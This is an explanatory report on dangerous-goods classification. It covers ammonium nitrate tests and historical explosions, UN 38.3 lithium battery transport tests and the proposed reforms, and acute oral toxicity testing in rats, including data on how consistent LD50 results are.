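Orica and other manufacturers gained from the change, but the evidence for it seems reasonable and the conditions are narrow. Still, the burning-pressure test ended up with a different purpose from the one Canada intended in 2000. Canada worried that a tanker crash followed by a fire could make some emulsions able to detonate, and argued that such products should not be in Division 5.1 because fire crews rely on the class. It wanted the test as an additional check, but under the 2018 rule the test is not required for an emulsion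 that passes the Koenen test.

Test 8(d) helps authorities decide whether an emulsion may travel in a portable tank. Sweden submitted a version of it in the United Nations' *Proposal for the adoption of a “Modified” Vented Pipe Test* (2004), and a working group was reviewing the test at a session in July 2026. At the same session, a southern African packaging association argued that test 8(a) does not really challenge the material's stability. It proposed a different heat test, in which a stable emulsion would have to reach more than 200°C before decomposing. According to Myndigheten för civilt försvar, the UN's experts on energetic materials supported further work on both tests, so neither has changed yet.

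### Six disasters

| Place and date | Ammonium nitrate | Deaths | Status of the material | Main official findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oppau, Germany, 1921 | About 4,500 tonnes of a mixed salt | Over 500 | Treated as non-hazardous | Cause not determined |
| Texas City, United States, 1947 | About 2,100 tonnes on the first ship | About 580 | Shipped as fertilizer | Fire in the hold; courts disagreed about the government's responsibility |
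| Toulouse, France, 2001 | 300 to 400 tonnes | About 30 | Rejected product in a factory store | Contact with an incompatible chemical |
| West, Texas, United States, 2013 | About 27 tonnes exploded | 15 | Oxidizer | Combustible building, weak regulation, homes too close |
| Tianjin, China, 2015 | About 800 tonnes | 165, and 8 missing | Oxidizer | Illegal storage and corrupt oversight |
| Beirut, Lebanon, 2020 | 2,750 tonnes in store | Over 200 | Oxidizer | Judicial investigation stalled for years |

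All of these accidents except Oppau began with a fire, involved contamination, or both. According to the UN/OECD summary of a December 2021 seminar, experts who had reviewed 23 accidents said that fire is a main cause of ammonium nitrate explosions. The quantity present does not predict the death toll very well. Oppau and Beirut both had thousands of tonnes, but only about a tenth of the salt exploded at Oppau and, by the FBI's estimate, about a fifth of the original shipment at Beirut.

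When classified ammonium nitrate causes a disaster, the test may have missed the hazard, the stored material may have differed from the sample tested, or the class may have been correct but the storage unsafe.

### Oppau and the sample that changed

The salt at Oppau was a mixture of ammonium nitrate and ammonium sulphate that set as hard as rock in the silo. Workers broke it up with small explosive charges. BASF, which owned the plant, had tested the method first and counts more than 20,000 such blasts without problems before 21 September 1921.

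In 1919 the operator concluded from tests that mixtures with less than 60% ammonium nitrate could not explode. The salt was about half ammonium nitrate, so the plant treated it as harmless. In 1921 the plant changed its production process and did not repeat the tests, according to ARIA, the French government's database of industrial accidents. The new process, which used spray drying, changed the salt's physical properties and how evenly its two ingredients mixed. Later experiments showed that these properties affect how easily the salt explodes.

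A parliamentary committee concluded that managers and inspectors had acted in good faith and that the explosion was an accident "whose causes cannot be reliably determined", as quoted in BASF's *100th anniversary of the Oppau explosion*. The changed process is the most plausible explanation, but it has not been proven.

The first two explanations overlap here, because the tests were too narrow, covering mainly the ratio of the two salts, and the material then changed in ways that the ratio did not capture. The long record of safe blasts was also weaker evidence than it looked. Even if the salt had never changed, 20,000 blasts without an accident would be compatible, at 95% confidence, with a true rate as high as one explosion in about 6,700 blasts. Once the salt changed, the old blasts were little evidence of how the new product would behave.

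Today's rules would treat the Oppau salt more strictly than the 1919 tests did. A straight nitrogen fertilizer with half ammonium nitrate and half ammonium sulphate is UN 2067 if it passes series 2, and possibly an explosive if it does not. However, section 39 requires a classification for any new *composition*, so a factory that changed its drying process but kept the recipe could easily conclude that it had nothing new to classify. The Manual's general introduction warns that density, particle size and humidity can affect a test result, so a careful manufacturer would test again, but the introduction does not clearly require it.

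### Texas City and Toulouse

At Texas City, a fire started among sacks of ammonium nitrate fertilizer in the hold of the *Grandcamp*. The captain closed the hatches and had steam pumped in to smother the fire and save the cargo. That can work with burning cotton, but ammonium nitrate supplies its own oxygen. The ship exploded, and another ship carrying the same fertilizer exploded the next day.

The UN scheme did not yet exist. The fertilizer came from government plants, and its grains had a wax-based coating to stop them sticking together, which would probably put it over today's limit for combustible material. A federal trial court found the government negligent, partly for failing to warn anyone of the danger. In 1953 the Supreme Court rejected the claims by four votes to three because the law protected the government's policy decisions from lawsuits, not because it found the fertilizer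 safe. The disaster is the best example of a hazard that the classification of the time missed, and the present composition limits largely correct that omission.

The ammonium nitrate in the store at the AZF factory in Toulouse no longer matched any approved product. It had failed quality checks or come back from other parts of the plant. After a long legal dispute, the French courts accepted that workers had accidentally brought an incompatible chemical into the store. A laboratory would have learned very little about this heap from even a perfect test of the factory's normal product.

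European law had another gap at the time. Fertilizers Europe points out that fertilizers under UN 2067 were classed as oxidizers for transport but did not count as dangerous under the separate EU rules for supply and labelling. The EU's adoption of the GHS was meant to remove such differences.

### West, Tianjin and Beirut

The third explanation fits the recent disasters best. At West, a fertilizer dealer kept ammonium nitrate in wooden bins inside a wooden building without sprinklers, close to homes and schools. The US Chemical Safety Board criticised the building, the lack of zoning and the gaps in federal regulation. Another federal agency concluded that someone set the fire deliberately, which is still disputed. Twelve of the fifteen dead were emergency responders.

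In Tianjin, the Chinese government's investigation traced the first fire to a different chemical, which had dried out and ignited in its container. The fire then reached the ammonium nitrate. The warehouse company had stored dangerous goods illegally and obtained its permits through corrupt connections. In Beirut, officials unloaded the nitrate from an abandoned ship in 2014 and left it in a port warehouse for almost six years, even though some officials repeatedly warned about it in writing.

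A more severe class might not have prevented any of these disasters. The people in charge in Tianjin and Beirut ignored rules for oxidizers and could have ignored rules for explosives too. The UN/OECD seminar similarly concluded that many international rules already exist and that countries need to implement them better.

Even so, the class was partly to blame. An oxidizer label warns firefighters that the goods will feed a fire, but not that a large heap in a burning building may explode, which the crew at West needed to know. The class describes the goods as offered for transport, and it is the same for one bag as for 2,750 tonnes. Storage law has to add the limits on quantity and distance, and where that law is weak, the label may give people false confidence.

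Some authorities also still have trouble with the science. Before the seminar, 43 countries sent 101 responses to a survey, and classification was among the main concerns. Respondents found it difficult to assess why ammonium nitrate detonates in some situations and not in others. Most countries had no explicit definition of "temporary" storage. Without one, a cargo due to leave a port within days can stay for years under rules written for short stays.

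### Which rules changed

According to BASF's *1921 / Explosion in Oppau*, the company stopped making the mixed salt after the explosion and did not resume until 1940, with a modified process. After Toulouse, the EU amended its major-accident law in 2003 to add a category for off-specification ammonium nitrate, with much lower quantity limits than for normal fertilizer. This addressed the second explanation directly, because a factory can no longer rely on the intended product's class when the material is off-specification.

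The response to West was weaker. The Chemical Safety Board recommended that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) add fertilizer-grade ammonium nitrate to its list of chemicals that require a formal accident-prevention programme. The EPA left the chemical off the list when it revised the programme in January 2017. At the time, it was still coordinating with the workplace safety regulator, which was considering changing its own rules. Nearly four years after the explosion, neither agency had closed this regulatory gap, though there may be a case for avoiding two overlapping programmes.

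Beirut led many governments to inspect more sites and review their laws. An amendment to the IMDG Code has also changed shipping rules. Ships may now carry UN 1942 and UN 2067 below deck only if the crew can open all the hatches in an emergency, according to *Crucial amendment to IMDG Code on ammonium nitrate sanctioned by the IMO*, a notice from the cargo handlers' association ICHCA. Open hatches let the crew ventilate the hold and fight the fire; the captain of the *Grandcamp* had closed his in 1947. ICHCA asked for clearer wording in 2022, and the rule became mandatory on 1 January 2026, as PortNews reports.

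## Testing lithium batteries for transport

Lithium-ion batteries reached the mass market in the 1990s, decades after the UN drew up its classes. They do not fit the classes for explosives, flammable liquids or oxidizers, so the UN put them in Class 9, the miscellaneous class. Before a manufacturer ships a battery commercially, samples of its design must normally pass the tests in section 38.3 of the Manual, known as UN 38.3.

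The main danger is thermal runaway, which Arora's *Rising Demand for Batteries Exposes Gaps in Shipping Regulations* explains from a ship insurer's viewpoint. A damaged, defective, overcharged or overheated cell starts to decompose, releasing heat that speeds up the decomposition. Neighbouring cells may then overheat too, so one cell can set fire to a whole container. Putting out the flames does not stop the reaction inside the cells, so crews have to keep cooling them.

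### Entries by chemistry

The UN originally had one pair of entries for all lithium batteries, UN 3090 and UN 3091. It later gave lithium-ion batteries their own numbers, and then did the same for sodium-ion batteries. Transport Community's *Legal regime for transport of batteries* (2024) includes these current entries:

| Chemistry | Shipped alone | With or inside equipment | Powering a vehicle |
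|---|---|---|---|
| Lithium metal (mostly not rechargeable) | UN 3090 | UN 3091 | UN 3557 |
| Lithium ion | UN 3480 | UN 3481 | UN 3556 |
| Sodium ion | UN 3551 | UN 3552 | UN 3558 |

The UN entries for lithium batteries do not indicate how badly a battery burns. A 500 Wh electric bicycle battery and a 60 kWh car battery are both UN 3480 when shipped alone, although the car battery stores 120 times as much energy.

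### The eight tests

The details below come from the seventh edition of the Manual.

| Test | What the laboratory does | What counts as failure |
|---|---|---|
| T.1 Altitude | Keeps the sample for at least 6 hours at 11.6 kilopascals, about a ninth of normal air pressure | Leakage, venting, rupture, disassembly, fire, or a voltage drop of more than 10% |
| T.2 Thermal | Moves the sample between 72°C and −40°C for ten cycles, with at least 6 hours at each temperature, or 12 for large samples | As for T.1 |
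| T.3 Vibration | Shakes it at 7 to 200 hertz for 3 hours in each of three positions | As for T.1 |
| T.4 Shock | Gives it 18 sharp shocks, of up to 150 times the acceleration of gravity | As for T.1 |
| T.5 Short circuit | Warms it to about 57°C and connects its terminals through less than 0.1 ohm | A case temperature above 170°C, or rupture, disassembly or fire during the test or within 6 hours |
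| T.6 Impact or crush | Drops a 9.1 kg weight from 61 cm onto a bar lying across the cell, or squeezes flat and thin cells with a force of up to 13 kilonewtons | A case temperature above 170°C, or disassembly or fire during the test or within 6 hours |
| T.7 Overcharge | Charges it for 24 hours at twice the maker's maximum recommended current | Disassembly or fire during the test or within 7 days |
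| T.8 Forced discharge | Drives current through a cell that is already empty | As for T.7 |

"Disassembly" means that a cell or battery bursts and solid pieces penetrate a wire mesh screen 25 cm away. A safety vent opening as designed counts as a failure in tests T.1 to T.4 but not in the later, harsher tests.

The laboratory puts the same samples through T.1 to T.5 in order, so the stress accumulates. It needs this many samples:

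| Type | T.1 to T.5 | T.6 | T.7 | T.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rechargeable cell | 10 | 10 | none | 20 |
| Non-rechargeable cell | 20 | 10 | none | 10 |
| Rechargeable battery of up to 12 kg | 8 | none | 8 | none |
| Rechargeable battery over 12 kg | 4 | none | 4 | none |

For rechargeable types, half the samples are new and half have been through 25 charging cycles. The cells inside a battery must also pass T.6 and T.8.

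These sample sizes are large enough to reveal a weak design but not a rare manufacturing defect. If all ten cells in a test pass, the true failure rate under those conditions could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. The Model Regulations therefore also require manufacturers to have a quality management programme.

If a battery stores more than 6,200 Wh and consists of batteries that have already passed the tests, the manufacturer need not test the complete unit, only verify that its design prevents overcharging, short circuits and excessive discharge between those batteries. A 60 kWh car battery can meet these conditions.

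The tests are still changing. United Nations (2025) lists amendments that define battery rupture in detail and cover how to measure the case temperature. In July 2026, a working group proposed further changes to T.2, T.3 and T.5. According to Myndigheten för civilt försvar, some delegates criticised the group's plan to adopt a NATO standard for the vibration test, because military conditions differ from those in civilian transport.

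### Who tests, and when to test again

Manufacturers may test their own batteries because the Manual does not require an independent or accredited laboratory. Unlike the results for most explosives, the results normally do not need an authority's approval. Some carriers and countries have additional requirements. For example, a November 2026 policy in China requires shippers to give the railway a test report.

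A manufacturer must test a battery again if a design change makes it a new type. A rechargeable battery counts as a new type if its energy changes by more than 20% or its voltage rises by more than 20%. If a company raises a laptop battery from 80 Wh to 99 Wh, the increase is almost 24%, so the battery needs new tests. A non-rechargeable battery counts as a new type if the mass of its cathode, anode or electrolyte changes by more than 0.1 g or 20%, whichever is greater.

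Any other change counts if it could make the battery fail a test. The Manual's examples include a different separator, a new vent and altered protective software. This rule would be hard to enforce through inspection alone, because the manufacturer decides whether a change could cause a failure and has to pay for the tests if it could.

The manufacturer must also produce a test summary. It identifies the manufacturer, the laboratory and the test report, describes the battery, including its mass and its energy or lithium content, and lists each test and whether the battery passed. It must also state which edition of the Manual the laboratory used. Britannia P&I's *International Maritime Dangerous Goods Code Amendment* (2025) describes a new note explaining that, to "make available" this summary, manufacturers and distributors must ensure that shippers and others in the supply chain can access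 it to confirm compliance.

### What a pass leaves out

The UN 38.3 tests determine whether a battery design may be transported, but they do not measure how severely the battery burns. Tests T.1 to T.8 check whether a battery withstands rough treatment without a dangerous reaction. None of them deliberately puts a cell into thermal runaway to measure the heat and gas released or to check whether the runaway spreads to the next cell. Two designs can therefore have identical test summaries even if a burning cell goes out by itself in one and destroys the whole battery in the other.

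Two cargo aircraft fires made this gap urgent. On 3 September 2010, a UPS Boeing 747 carrying a large number of lithium batteries caught fire after leaving Dubai and crashed, killing both pilots. Investigators traced the fire to an area of the cargo that contained lithium batteries, and found that at least three battery shipments should have been declared as Class 9 but were not. On 28 July 2011, an Asiana Boeing 747 carrying lithium-ion batteries and flammable liquids caught fire and crashed off South Korea, killing both pilots. The Korean investigation could not establish what caused the fire, so this crash is weaker evidence of the danger from batteries than the Dubai crash.

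Since 2016, air transport rules have banned lithium-ion batteries shipped alone as cargo on passenger aircraft and have normally limited their charge to 30% of capacity on cargo aircraft. Charge matters because a fuller battery tends to react more violently. According to Freight News' *Same rules for sodium and lithium ion batteries*, the limit also covers batteries packed with equipment and those in vehicles from 1 January 2026. For batteries inside equipment, the 30% level is generally a recommendation.

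The air restrictions apply to safe and dangerous designs alike. According to ICAO's *Update on the Development of a Hazard-Based Classification System for Lithium Batteries* (2025), the organization's governing bodies had no way to identify each battery type's specific hazards and communicate them to airlines. In 2016, ICAO raised this with the UN Sub-Committee, which set up a working group that first met in Montreal in March 2017.

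China's railways already sort lithium batteries further after UN 38.3 testing. Legal Daily's *锂电池铁路运输技术标准发布* (2026) reports a new rail standard for lithium batteries, in force since 1 November 2026. The National Railway Administration's *国家铁路局 工业和信息化部 国家能源局 中国国家铁路集团有限公司关于加快提升锂电池铁路运输服务保障能力的意见* (2026), a policy issued jointly with two other government bodies and the national railway company, sets conditions for trial shipments of vehicle batteries. Lithium iron phosphate batteries from approved manufacturers may travel in ordinary containers. So may nickel-based "ternary" batteries if they are charged to no more than 30%. Other batteries that meet the rail standard need special containers with fire-resistant materials, insulation, pressure relief and venting. Chemistry and charge are easy to check but only roughly indicate how a particular design burns.

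### Grading batteries by how they burn

The UN working group proposes to measure a battery's hazard directly. Americase describes new tests of whether thermal runaway spreads and how much heat and flammable gas the battery releases. The results would place the battery in one of five categories, A to E, with E for those that show little or no hazard. The new tests would supplement UN 38.3, so a battery would still have to pass T.1 to T.8.

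Dardenne (2024), in *Update on Progress Made by the UN Sub-Committee's Informal Working Group*, says that testing will be mandatory and the baseline test will use a fully charged battery. By 2025, most of the working group also wanted batteries shipped with less charge to move to a milder category. Some members worried that companies further down the supply chain would struggle with a battery whose description changes with its charge. In July 2026, delegates added that any such rule needs an easy way to check the charge. The Sub-Committee did not support a British proposal to require the charge level on documents and packages.

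Good packaging can move a detonator from Division 1.1 to 1.4S, but the working group decided that it will not change a battery's category. The group would instead use test results, such as evidence that air gaps can stop thermal runaway from spreading, to set packing requirements. This seems sensible for goods that people often repack, because the category stays valid when the packaging changes.

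The group has had more trouble deciding how many UN numbers to create. In 2025, it planned separate entries for two chemistry groups, for batteries with and without equipment, and for four or five categories, which would give 16 or 20 entries. The proposal for July 2026 had only four, but some delegates feared that so few would move the details into a complicated set of special provisions. The group then agreed on 10 to 12, although some delegates still want more.

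Cost is the main objection. MDTC, an industry group for medical devices, supports the principle but estimates that the tests would cost $25,000 to $35,000 per battery design, which is $5 million to $7 million for a company with 200 designs. MDTC also warns that more batteries could need labels and transport documents, and asks the group to collect more evidence on costs and benefits before introducing the whole system.

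The potential benefits are clearest for safer designs. ICAO reports tests under a draft protocol in which no all-solid-state lithium-ion cell went into thermal runaway. Under the present entries, this result does not earn such a cell a milder classification. South Korea has proposed defining these batteries in UN 38.3, either by their materials or by how they function. Under the hazard-based system, a manufacturer could earn a milder category through test results without waiting for regulators to agree on a definition.

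The old and new systems would run in parallel for a long transition. The Sub-Committee has not set an end date, though one suggestion is 2032 at the earliest.

### A division for batteries

The United States has proposed splitting Class 9 into four divisions: 9.1 for environmentally hazardous substances, 9.2 for energy storage, 9.3 for low-hazard energetic articles and 9.4 for everything else. Division 9.2 has the most support because battery fires require a different emergency response from most Class 9 goods. A fire crew would know from the division that the cargo contains batteries, and from the hazard category how they are likely to burn.

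The other divisions are more contentious. Some experts doubted that environmentally hazardous substances need their own division. The ammunition makers' group SAAMI argued that Class 9 should contain only very low hazards and that including batteries could undermine it. Britain supported a split but objected that an exploding-bomb symbol on Division 9.3 goods could make them look more dangerous than Division 1.4 explosives.

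The Sub-Committee did not decide on the Class 9 split or the hazard-based system in July 2026. Both were due to return at its 69th session, scheduled for 23 November to 1 December. The UN publishes its official report some weeks after a session, and manufacturers should check it before planning for either change.

### Special provision 188

Most phones and laptops travel under special provision 188, which exempts small batteries from most of the dangerous goods rules. *CINS recommendations on SP188 lithium ion batteries* (Arora, 2026) gives the general limits as 20 Wh for a lithium-ion cell and 100 Wh for a battery. Cells and batteries within these limits must still pass the UN 38.3 tests, and the shipper must protect them from short circuits. Packages normally need a battery mark and, unless they contain equipment, may weigh no more than 30 kg.

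The provision limits each battery and most packages, but not the number of packages in a container. IMO's *Batteries* (2026), a paper from five governments and nine industry groups, gives the example of 4,200 laptops with 99 Wh batteries in one 40-foot container. Together they store about 416 kWh, as much as three or four electric cars. The laptops would not have to be declared to the ship, although a single electric car in the same container would.

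The paper also describes a fire on the *X-Press Godavari* as it sailed from Malaysia to India. One container held rechargeable torches and 500 cartons of lithium-ion batteries weighing 7,540 kg. The crew fought the fire for about 90 minutes before learning what was burning. The shipper had followed special provision 188 and had a certificate for the cargo.

Investigators thought that prolonged heat, with air temperatures of up to 30°C and direct sun on the container, probably caused a short circuit that started the fire. This does not fully explain the fire, because samples must survive 72°C in T.2 and a deliberate short circuit in T.5. The batteries may also have had a defect that the tested samples did not. Declaring the cargo might not have prevented the fire, but the crew would have known what was burning.

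The World Shipping Council, which represents container lines, took up the case publicly in September 2026. *World Shipping Council Calls for IMO Action on Lithium Battery Cargo Safety* (Schuler, 2026) quotes its chief executive saying that the exemption was never meant "to make entire container loads invisible". The Council also cites insurance figures showing a container ship fire every 17 days on average. This is weaker support because it counts all fires, without separating out those that involved exempt batteries.

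The Council and its allies want shippers to declare exempt batteries when a container holds more than a set amount, and perhaps to put warning placards on the container. The IMO paper leaves the amount blank. A limit in kilograms would be easier to check but less precise than one in watt-hours. A sea rule for nickel-metal hydride batteries already uses 100 kg per container. If the UN adopted that limit, four full 30 kg packages would require a declaration, so the rule would probably cover a large share of ordinary electronics freight. A higher limit would spare small shippers and still cover a load like the one on the *X-Press Godavari*.

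Steamship Mutual's *CINS Recommendation Paper* reports that CINS, a cargo incident reporting network, wants mandatory declaration as well as container limits. The case for a container limit is strong even without better statistics, because the hazard grows with the load and crews need to know about it.

Regulators have been slow to respond. The World Shipping Council's *SP188 Exemptions in Containerised Transport* went to the UN Sub-Committee in July 2026, but the Sub-Committee ran out of time and carried the paper over. The IMO sub-committee for cargoes was due to consider the parallel proposal from 14 to 18 September. On 29 November, Arora still described the exemption as letting large quantities move without a declaration. The sponsors want the change included in the sea code amendment that becomes mandatory on 1 January 2030.

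Manufacturers want higher limits for individual cells. China asked the Sub-Committee in July to raise the cell limit from 20 to 40 Wh, citing test data in which cells from 2 to 50 Wh behaved similarly. The Sub-Committee declined because most delegates wanted more data and thought safety, not market demand, should determine the limit. But at the same session it adopted a 50 Wh limit for single-cell batteries, which are cells fitted with parts such as a case or terminals. They must pass the single-cell battery tests, including the overcharge test, but the higher limit would let shippers put more energy into an undeclared container.

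## Measuring acute toxicity and assigning a category

Acute toxicity is harm from a single dose or a short exposure. Laboratories have traditionally measured it in live animals, usually rats. The test produces a number, and the substance's category depends on where that number falls among a few fixed limits.

### The dose that kills half

Early pharmacologists compared drugs by the smallest dose that killed an animal. This was unreliable because animals of the same species differ in sensitivity, so the result depended on which animals were tested. In 1927 the British pharmacologist J. W. Trevan proposed using the dose that kills half of the animals, the LD50. The LD50 is the easiest lethal dose to estimate because a small change in dose near it greatly changes the number of deaths. By contrast, the dose that kills 1% depends on a few unusually sensitive animals.

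The LD50 is a statistical estimate in milligrams per kilogram of body weight. *Test Guideline No. 425 Acute Oral Toxicity* (2022), one of the OECD's standard methods, assumes that animals' tolerances follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale of dose. The width of the curve varies between substances, and the LD50 does not reflect it. Suppose two substances both have an LD50 of 300 mg/kg, which puts them in the same category. If the curve for one has the guideline's default width, a dose of 100 mg/kg would kill about 17% of the rats. If the curve for the other is four times narrower, the same dose would kill fewer than one rat in 10,000.

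### Categories and packing groups

These are the limits for substances that are swallowed:

| LD50 by mouth (mg/kg) | GHS category | Transport packing group |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 5 | 1 | I |
| Over 5, up to 50 | 2 | II |
| Over 50, up to 300 | 3 | III |
| Over 300, up to 2,000 | 4 | None |
| Over 2,000, up to 5,000 | 5 | None |

If people reacted exactly like rats, the Category 1 limit would be 0.35 g for a 70 kg adult, and the Category 4 limit would be 140 g. The first four categories are the same in REACH Online's *Criteria for classification of substances as acutely toxic*, which reproduces EU law, and in OSHA's *Appendix A to §1910.1200*, the American workplace rule. Category 5 is optional, and neither the EU nor OSHA includes it.

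A substance with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg is therefore in Category 4. Its supplier must label it "Harmful if swallowed", but for transport it falls outside Division 6.1 (toxic substances). If it has no other hazard, it travels as ordinary freight. This difference is reasonable, because a 70 kg adult would have to swallow about 70 g to reach that dose, which is unlikely in a transport accident. At home or at work, the same substance may be in an open container every day, sometimes within reach of a child.

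The limits for skin contact and inhalation are different. For skin contact, the first four categories end at 50, 200, 1,000 and 2,000 mg/kg. The most dangerous route determines the packing group, so a substance with an LD50 of 1,000 mg/kg by mouth and 150 mg/kg through the skin is in packing group II.

The transport and supply limits used to match less well. The upper limit for packing group III was once 200 mg/kg for solids and 500 mg/kg for liquids, so a liquid at 400 mg/kg counted as toxic in transport but a solid at 250 mg/kg did not. A single limit of 300 mg/kg for both later removed that difference.

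### Why the OECD deleted the classical test

In the classical test, OECD Guideline 401, laboratories gave groups of animals different doses and counted the deaths over 14 days. The 1981 version required 30 animals. A 1987 revision reduced this to 20, but OECD (2001) still called Guideline 401 "the most heavily criticised test in terms of animal welfare".

Three alternatives to Guideline 401 existed in the 1990s, but they could not provide some information that certain regulators needed, such as an exact LD50 with a confidence interval. OECD's *Proposal for the Updating of Three Guidelines and the Deletion of One* (2001) describes how experts revised the alternatives until Guideline 401 became obsolete. Laboratories then had a year to learn the new methods. OECD's *Test No. 401 Acute Oral Toxicity* gives 17 December 2002 as the date the old guideline ended.

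OECD countries have agreed to accept each other's safety data if the laboratory used an OECD guideline. Deleting Guideline 401 did not make the test illegal, but studies begun after the deletion lost that guarantee, so a company might have to repeat them by another method. Studies begun earlier remain acceptable, and some substances still have categories based on them.

### Three replacement tests

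ICCVAM's *Relevant Federal Acute Oral Toxicity Regulations and Testing Guidelines* (2006), from the US committee that evaluates alternatives to animal tests, includes the OECD's comparison of the new methods:

| | Fixed dose (420) | Acute toxic class (423) | Up-and-down (425) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doses (mg/kg) | 5, 50, 300, 2,000 | 5, 50, 300, 2,000 | Steps of about 3.2 times, such as 55, 175 and 550 |
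| Animals per step | 1 in the preliminary study, then 5 per dose | 3 | 1 |
| What decides the next step | Signs of poisoning, or deaths | Deaths | Deaths |
| Typical number of animals | 5 to 7 | 7 | 6 to 9 |
| Typical number of deaths | 1 | 2 to 3 | 2 to 3 |
| Result | A range for the LD50 | A range for the LD50 | An LD50, usually with a confidence interval |

All three methods normally use young adult female rats, because females tend to be slightly more sensitive where the sexes differ. The laboratory gives the dose through a stomach tube and observes each rat for 14 days. It humanely kills any rat that is dying or in severe, lasting distress, and counts that rat among the deaths.

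The **fixed dose procedure** is the only one of the three methods designed to avoid deaths. The laboratory looks for "evident toxicity", meaning signs clear enough to predict that the next fixed dose would kill most of the animals or cause severe suffering. OECD's *Acute Oral Toxicity* (2001) is the guideline for this method.

1. If little is known about the substance, one rat receives 300 mg/kg. If it dies, the next rat receives 50 mg/kg. If it shows no effect, the next receives 2,000 mg/kg.
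2. Once a suitable dose is found, four more rats receive it, making a group of five.
3. If two or more of the five die, the laboratory tests a lower dose. If none shows any sign of poisoning, it tests a higher one.
4. If there is evident toxicity and no more than one death, the test stops. At 300 mg/kg this result means Category 4, because most rats would probably die at 2,000 mg/kg.

The laboratory never repeats a dose that killed a rat in the preliminary study. Recognising evident toxicity takes judgement, so NC3Rs (2022), a British centre that promotes alternatives to animal experiments, analysed pairs of studies to find which signs at one dose predict toxicity at the next.

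In the **acute toxic class method**, three rats receive one of four fixed doses, starting at 300 mg/kg if little is known about the substance. If two or three rats die, the laboratory normally tests the next lower dose. If one or none dies, it repeats the dose in three more rats before moving up. For example, if six rats survive 300 mg/kg and three then die at 2,000 mg/kg, the LD50 lies between those doses and the substance is in Category 4. Most tests take two to four steps.

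**Up-and-down procedure.** The laboratory doses one rat at a time, usually 48 hours apart. If a rat survives, the next receives about 3.2 times as much, and if it dies, the next receives about 3.2 times less. The default starting dose is 175 mg/kg. The test stops as soon as one of these things happens:

- Three rats in a row survive the highest dose.
- The outcome changes between survival and death five times within six consecutive rats.
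- At least four rats have followed the first change of outcome, and the data support the estimated LD50 much better than a value 2.5 times higher or lower.
- The laboratory has tested 15 rats.

If a substance is probably harmless, the laboratory can start with a limit test at 2,000 mg/kg instead. If the first rat dies, the laboratory runs the full test. If it survives, up to four more rats receive the same dose, and the substance passes if at least three of the five survive. The test is deliberately strict near the limit. If the LD50 were exactly 2,000 mg/kg, each rat would have an even chance of survival, but the substance would pass only 34% of the time.

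None of the methods works well when the death rate rises slowly with dose. For such substances, the fixed dose procedure tends to assign a category that is too severe and almost never one that is too mild. The acute toxic class method can err in either direction, and its chance of assigning too mild a category can reach about 26% even when the death rate does not rise extremely slowly. The up-and-down procedure is impractical for poisons that take five days or more to kill, because testers must see the outcome for one rat before dosing the next.

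These differences favour the fixed dose procedure when the test is used only for labelling. A regulator that needs an LD50, for example to calculate risks to wildlife, has good reason to prefer the up-and-down procedure, which the US Environmental Protection Agency recommends.

### One up-and-down sequence

The guideline's worked example has an upper limit of 5,000 mg/kg, which laboratories may use only if a regulator has a specific need for it.

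| Rat | Dose (mg/kg) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 175 | Survives |
| 2 | 550 | Survives |
| 3 | 1,750 | Dies |
| 4 | 550 | Survives |
| 5 | 1,750 | Dies |
| 6 | 550 | Survives |
| 7 | 1,750 | Survives |
| 8 | 5,000 | Dies |
| 9 | 1,750 | Dies |

The outcome first changed at rat 3, so the laboratory could first check the statistical rule after rat 7. If rat 7 had died, its death would have been the fifth change within six rats and the test would have ended. The rat survived, so the test continued.

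After rat 9, the laboratory roughly estimates the LD50 as the geometric mean of the doses for rats 2 to 9, which is 1,293 mg/kg. It then calculates how probable the observed outcomes would be if that were the true value. For a rat given dose *d*, the probability of death is F[(log *d* − log LD50) / 0.5], where F is the cumulative normal distribution and 0.5 is the default width of the tolerance curve. Rat 1 survived, and the formula gives it a 4% chance of death, so the probability of its observed outcome is 96%.

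Multiplying the nine probabilities gives 0.0337. The same calculation gives 0.0080 for an LD50 2.5 times lower and 0.0098 for one 2.5 times higher. The rough estimate is therefore 4.2 times as well supported as the lower value and 3.4 times as well supported as the higher one. Both ratios exceed the required 2.5, so the test stops.

The final LD50 comes from a separate rule. All the rats on doses below 1,750 mg/kg survived, and the one on a higher dose died. Only at 1,750 mg/kg did some rats die and others survive. Under the guideline, that dose is therefore the LD50, which means Category 4 and no toxic class for transport. It is 35% higher than the rough estimate from the same nine rats, but both give the same category. The test takes at least 30 days, with 16 days of dosing and 14 days of observation after the last dose.

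### How often a repeat test gives the same category

Laboratories have compared their LD50 results since at least the 1960s. *Evaluation of Variability Across Rat Acute Oral Systemic Toxicity Studies* (Karmaus, Mansouri and colleagues, 2022) lists comparisons by Griffith in 1964, Weil and colleagues in 1966 and 1967, and Hunter and colleagues in 1979. These studies examined how factors such as the rats' strain or age affected results, but each covered fewer than 30 chemicals. In 2010, Hoffmann and colleagues compiled published rat results for 88 chemicals. The typical standard deviation was 0.17 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.5.

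Karmaus and colleagues assembled a much larger set from public databases and the EU chemicals agency. They removed duplicates and obvious errors, such as the two ends of a confidence interval recorded as separate studies. This left 5,826 exact LD50 values for 1,885 chemicals, each with at least two values. Adding results that were only ranges or limits gave 7,574 results for 2,441 chemicals, which they used to calculate how often repeated studies gave the same GHS category:

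| Category in one study | Same category | More severe | Milder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | – | 47% |
| 2 | 49% | 8% | 43% |
| 3 | 62% | 7% | 31% |
| 4 | 66% | 12% | 22% |
| 5 (here, anything over 2,000 mg/kg) | 75% | 25% | – |

The average agreement is about 60%. The true figure may be lower, because the formula counts all of a chemical's results, including the one that put it in the category. A chemical with two studies that gave different categories therefore scores 50% instead of 0%. On the other hand, Karmaus and colleagues kept only one copy of identical values, since they often could not tell whether two databases had recorded the same study. This probably removed some genuine agreement. In a simpler count that avoids the formula's problem, 969 of the 2,441 chemicals (40%) had results in more than one GHS category.

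Repeat results for the most toxic categories were milder far more often than they were more severe. This is partly because most chemicals in the data have low toxicity, so an unusually severe result is more likely to be an outlier. With this pattern, a company that could report only the result it preferred would have a fair chance of replacing a Category 2 result with a milder one by paying for another test.

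Some of the disagreements were very large. For example, two studies of iridium tetrachloride gave 4.67 and 1,560 mg/kg, which are in Categories 1 and 4. Karmaus and colleagues looked for an explanation in the chemicals' structures, physical properties and uses, and found none. They concluded that the disagreements probably came from differences between the animals or in how laboratories ran the tests, but they lacked the study details to check this.

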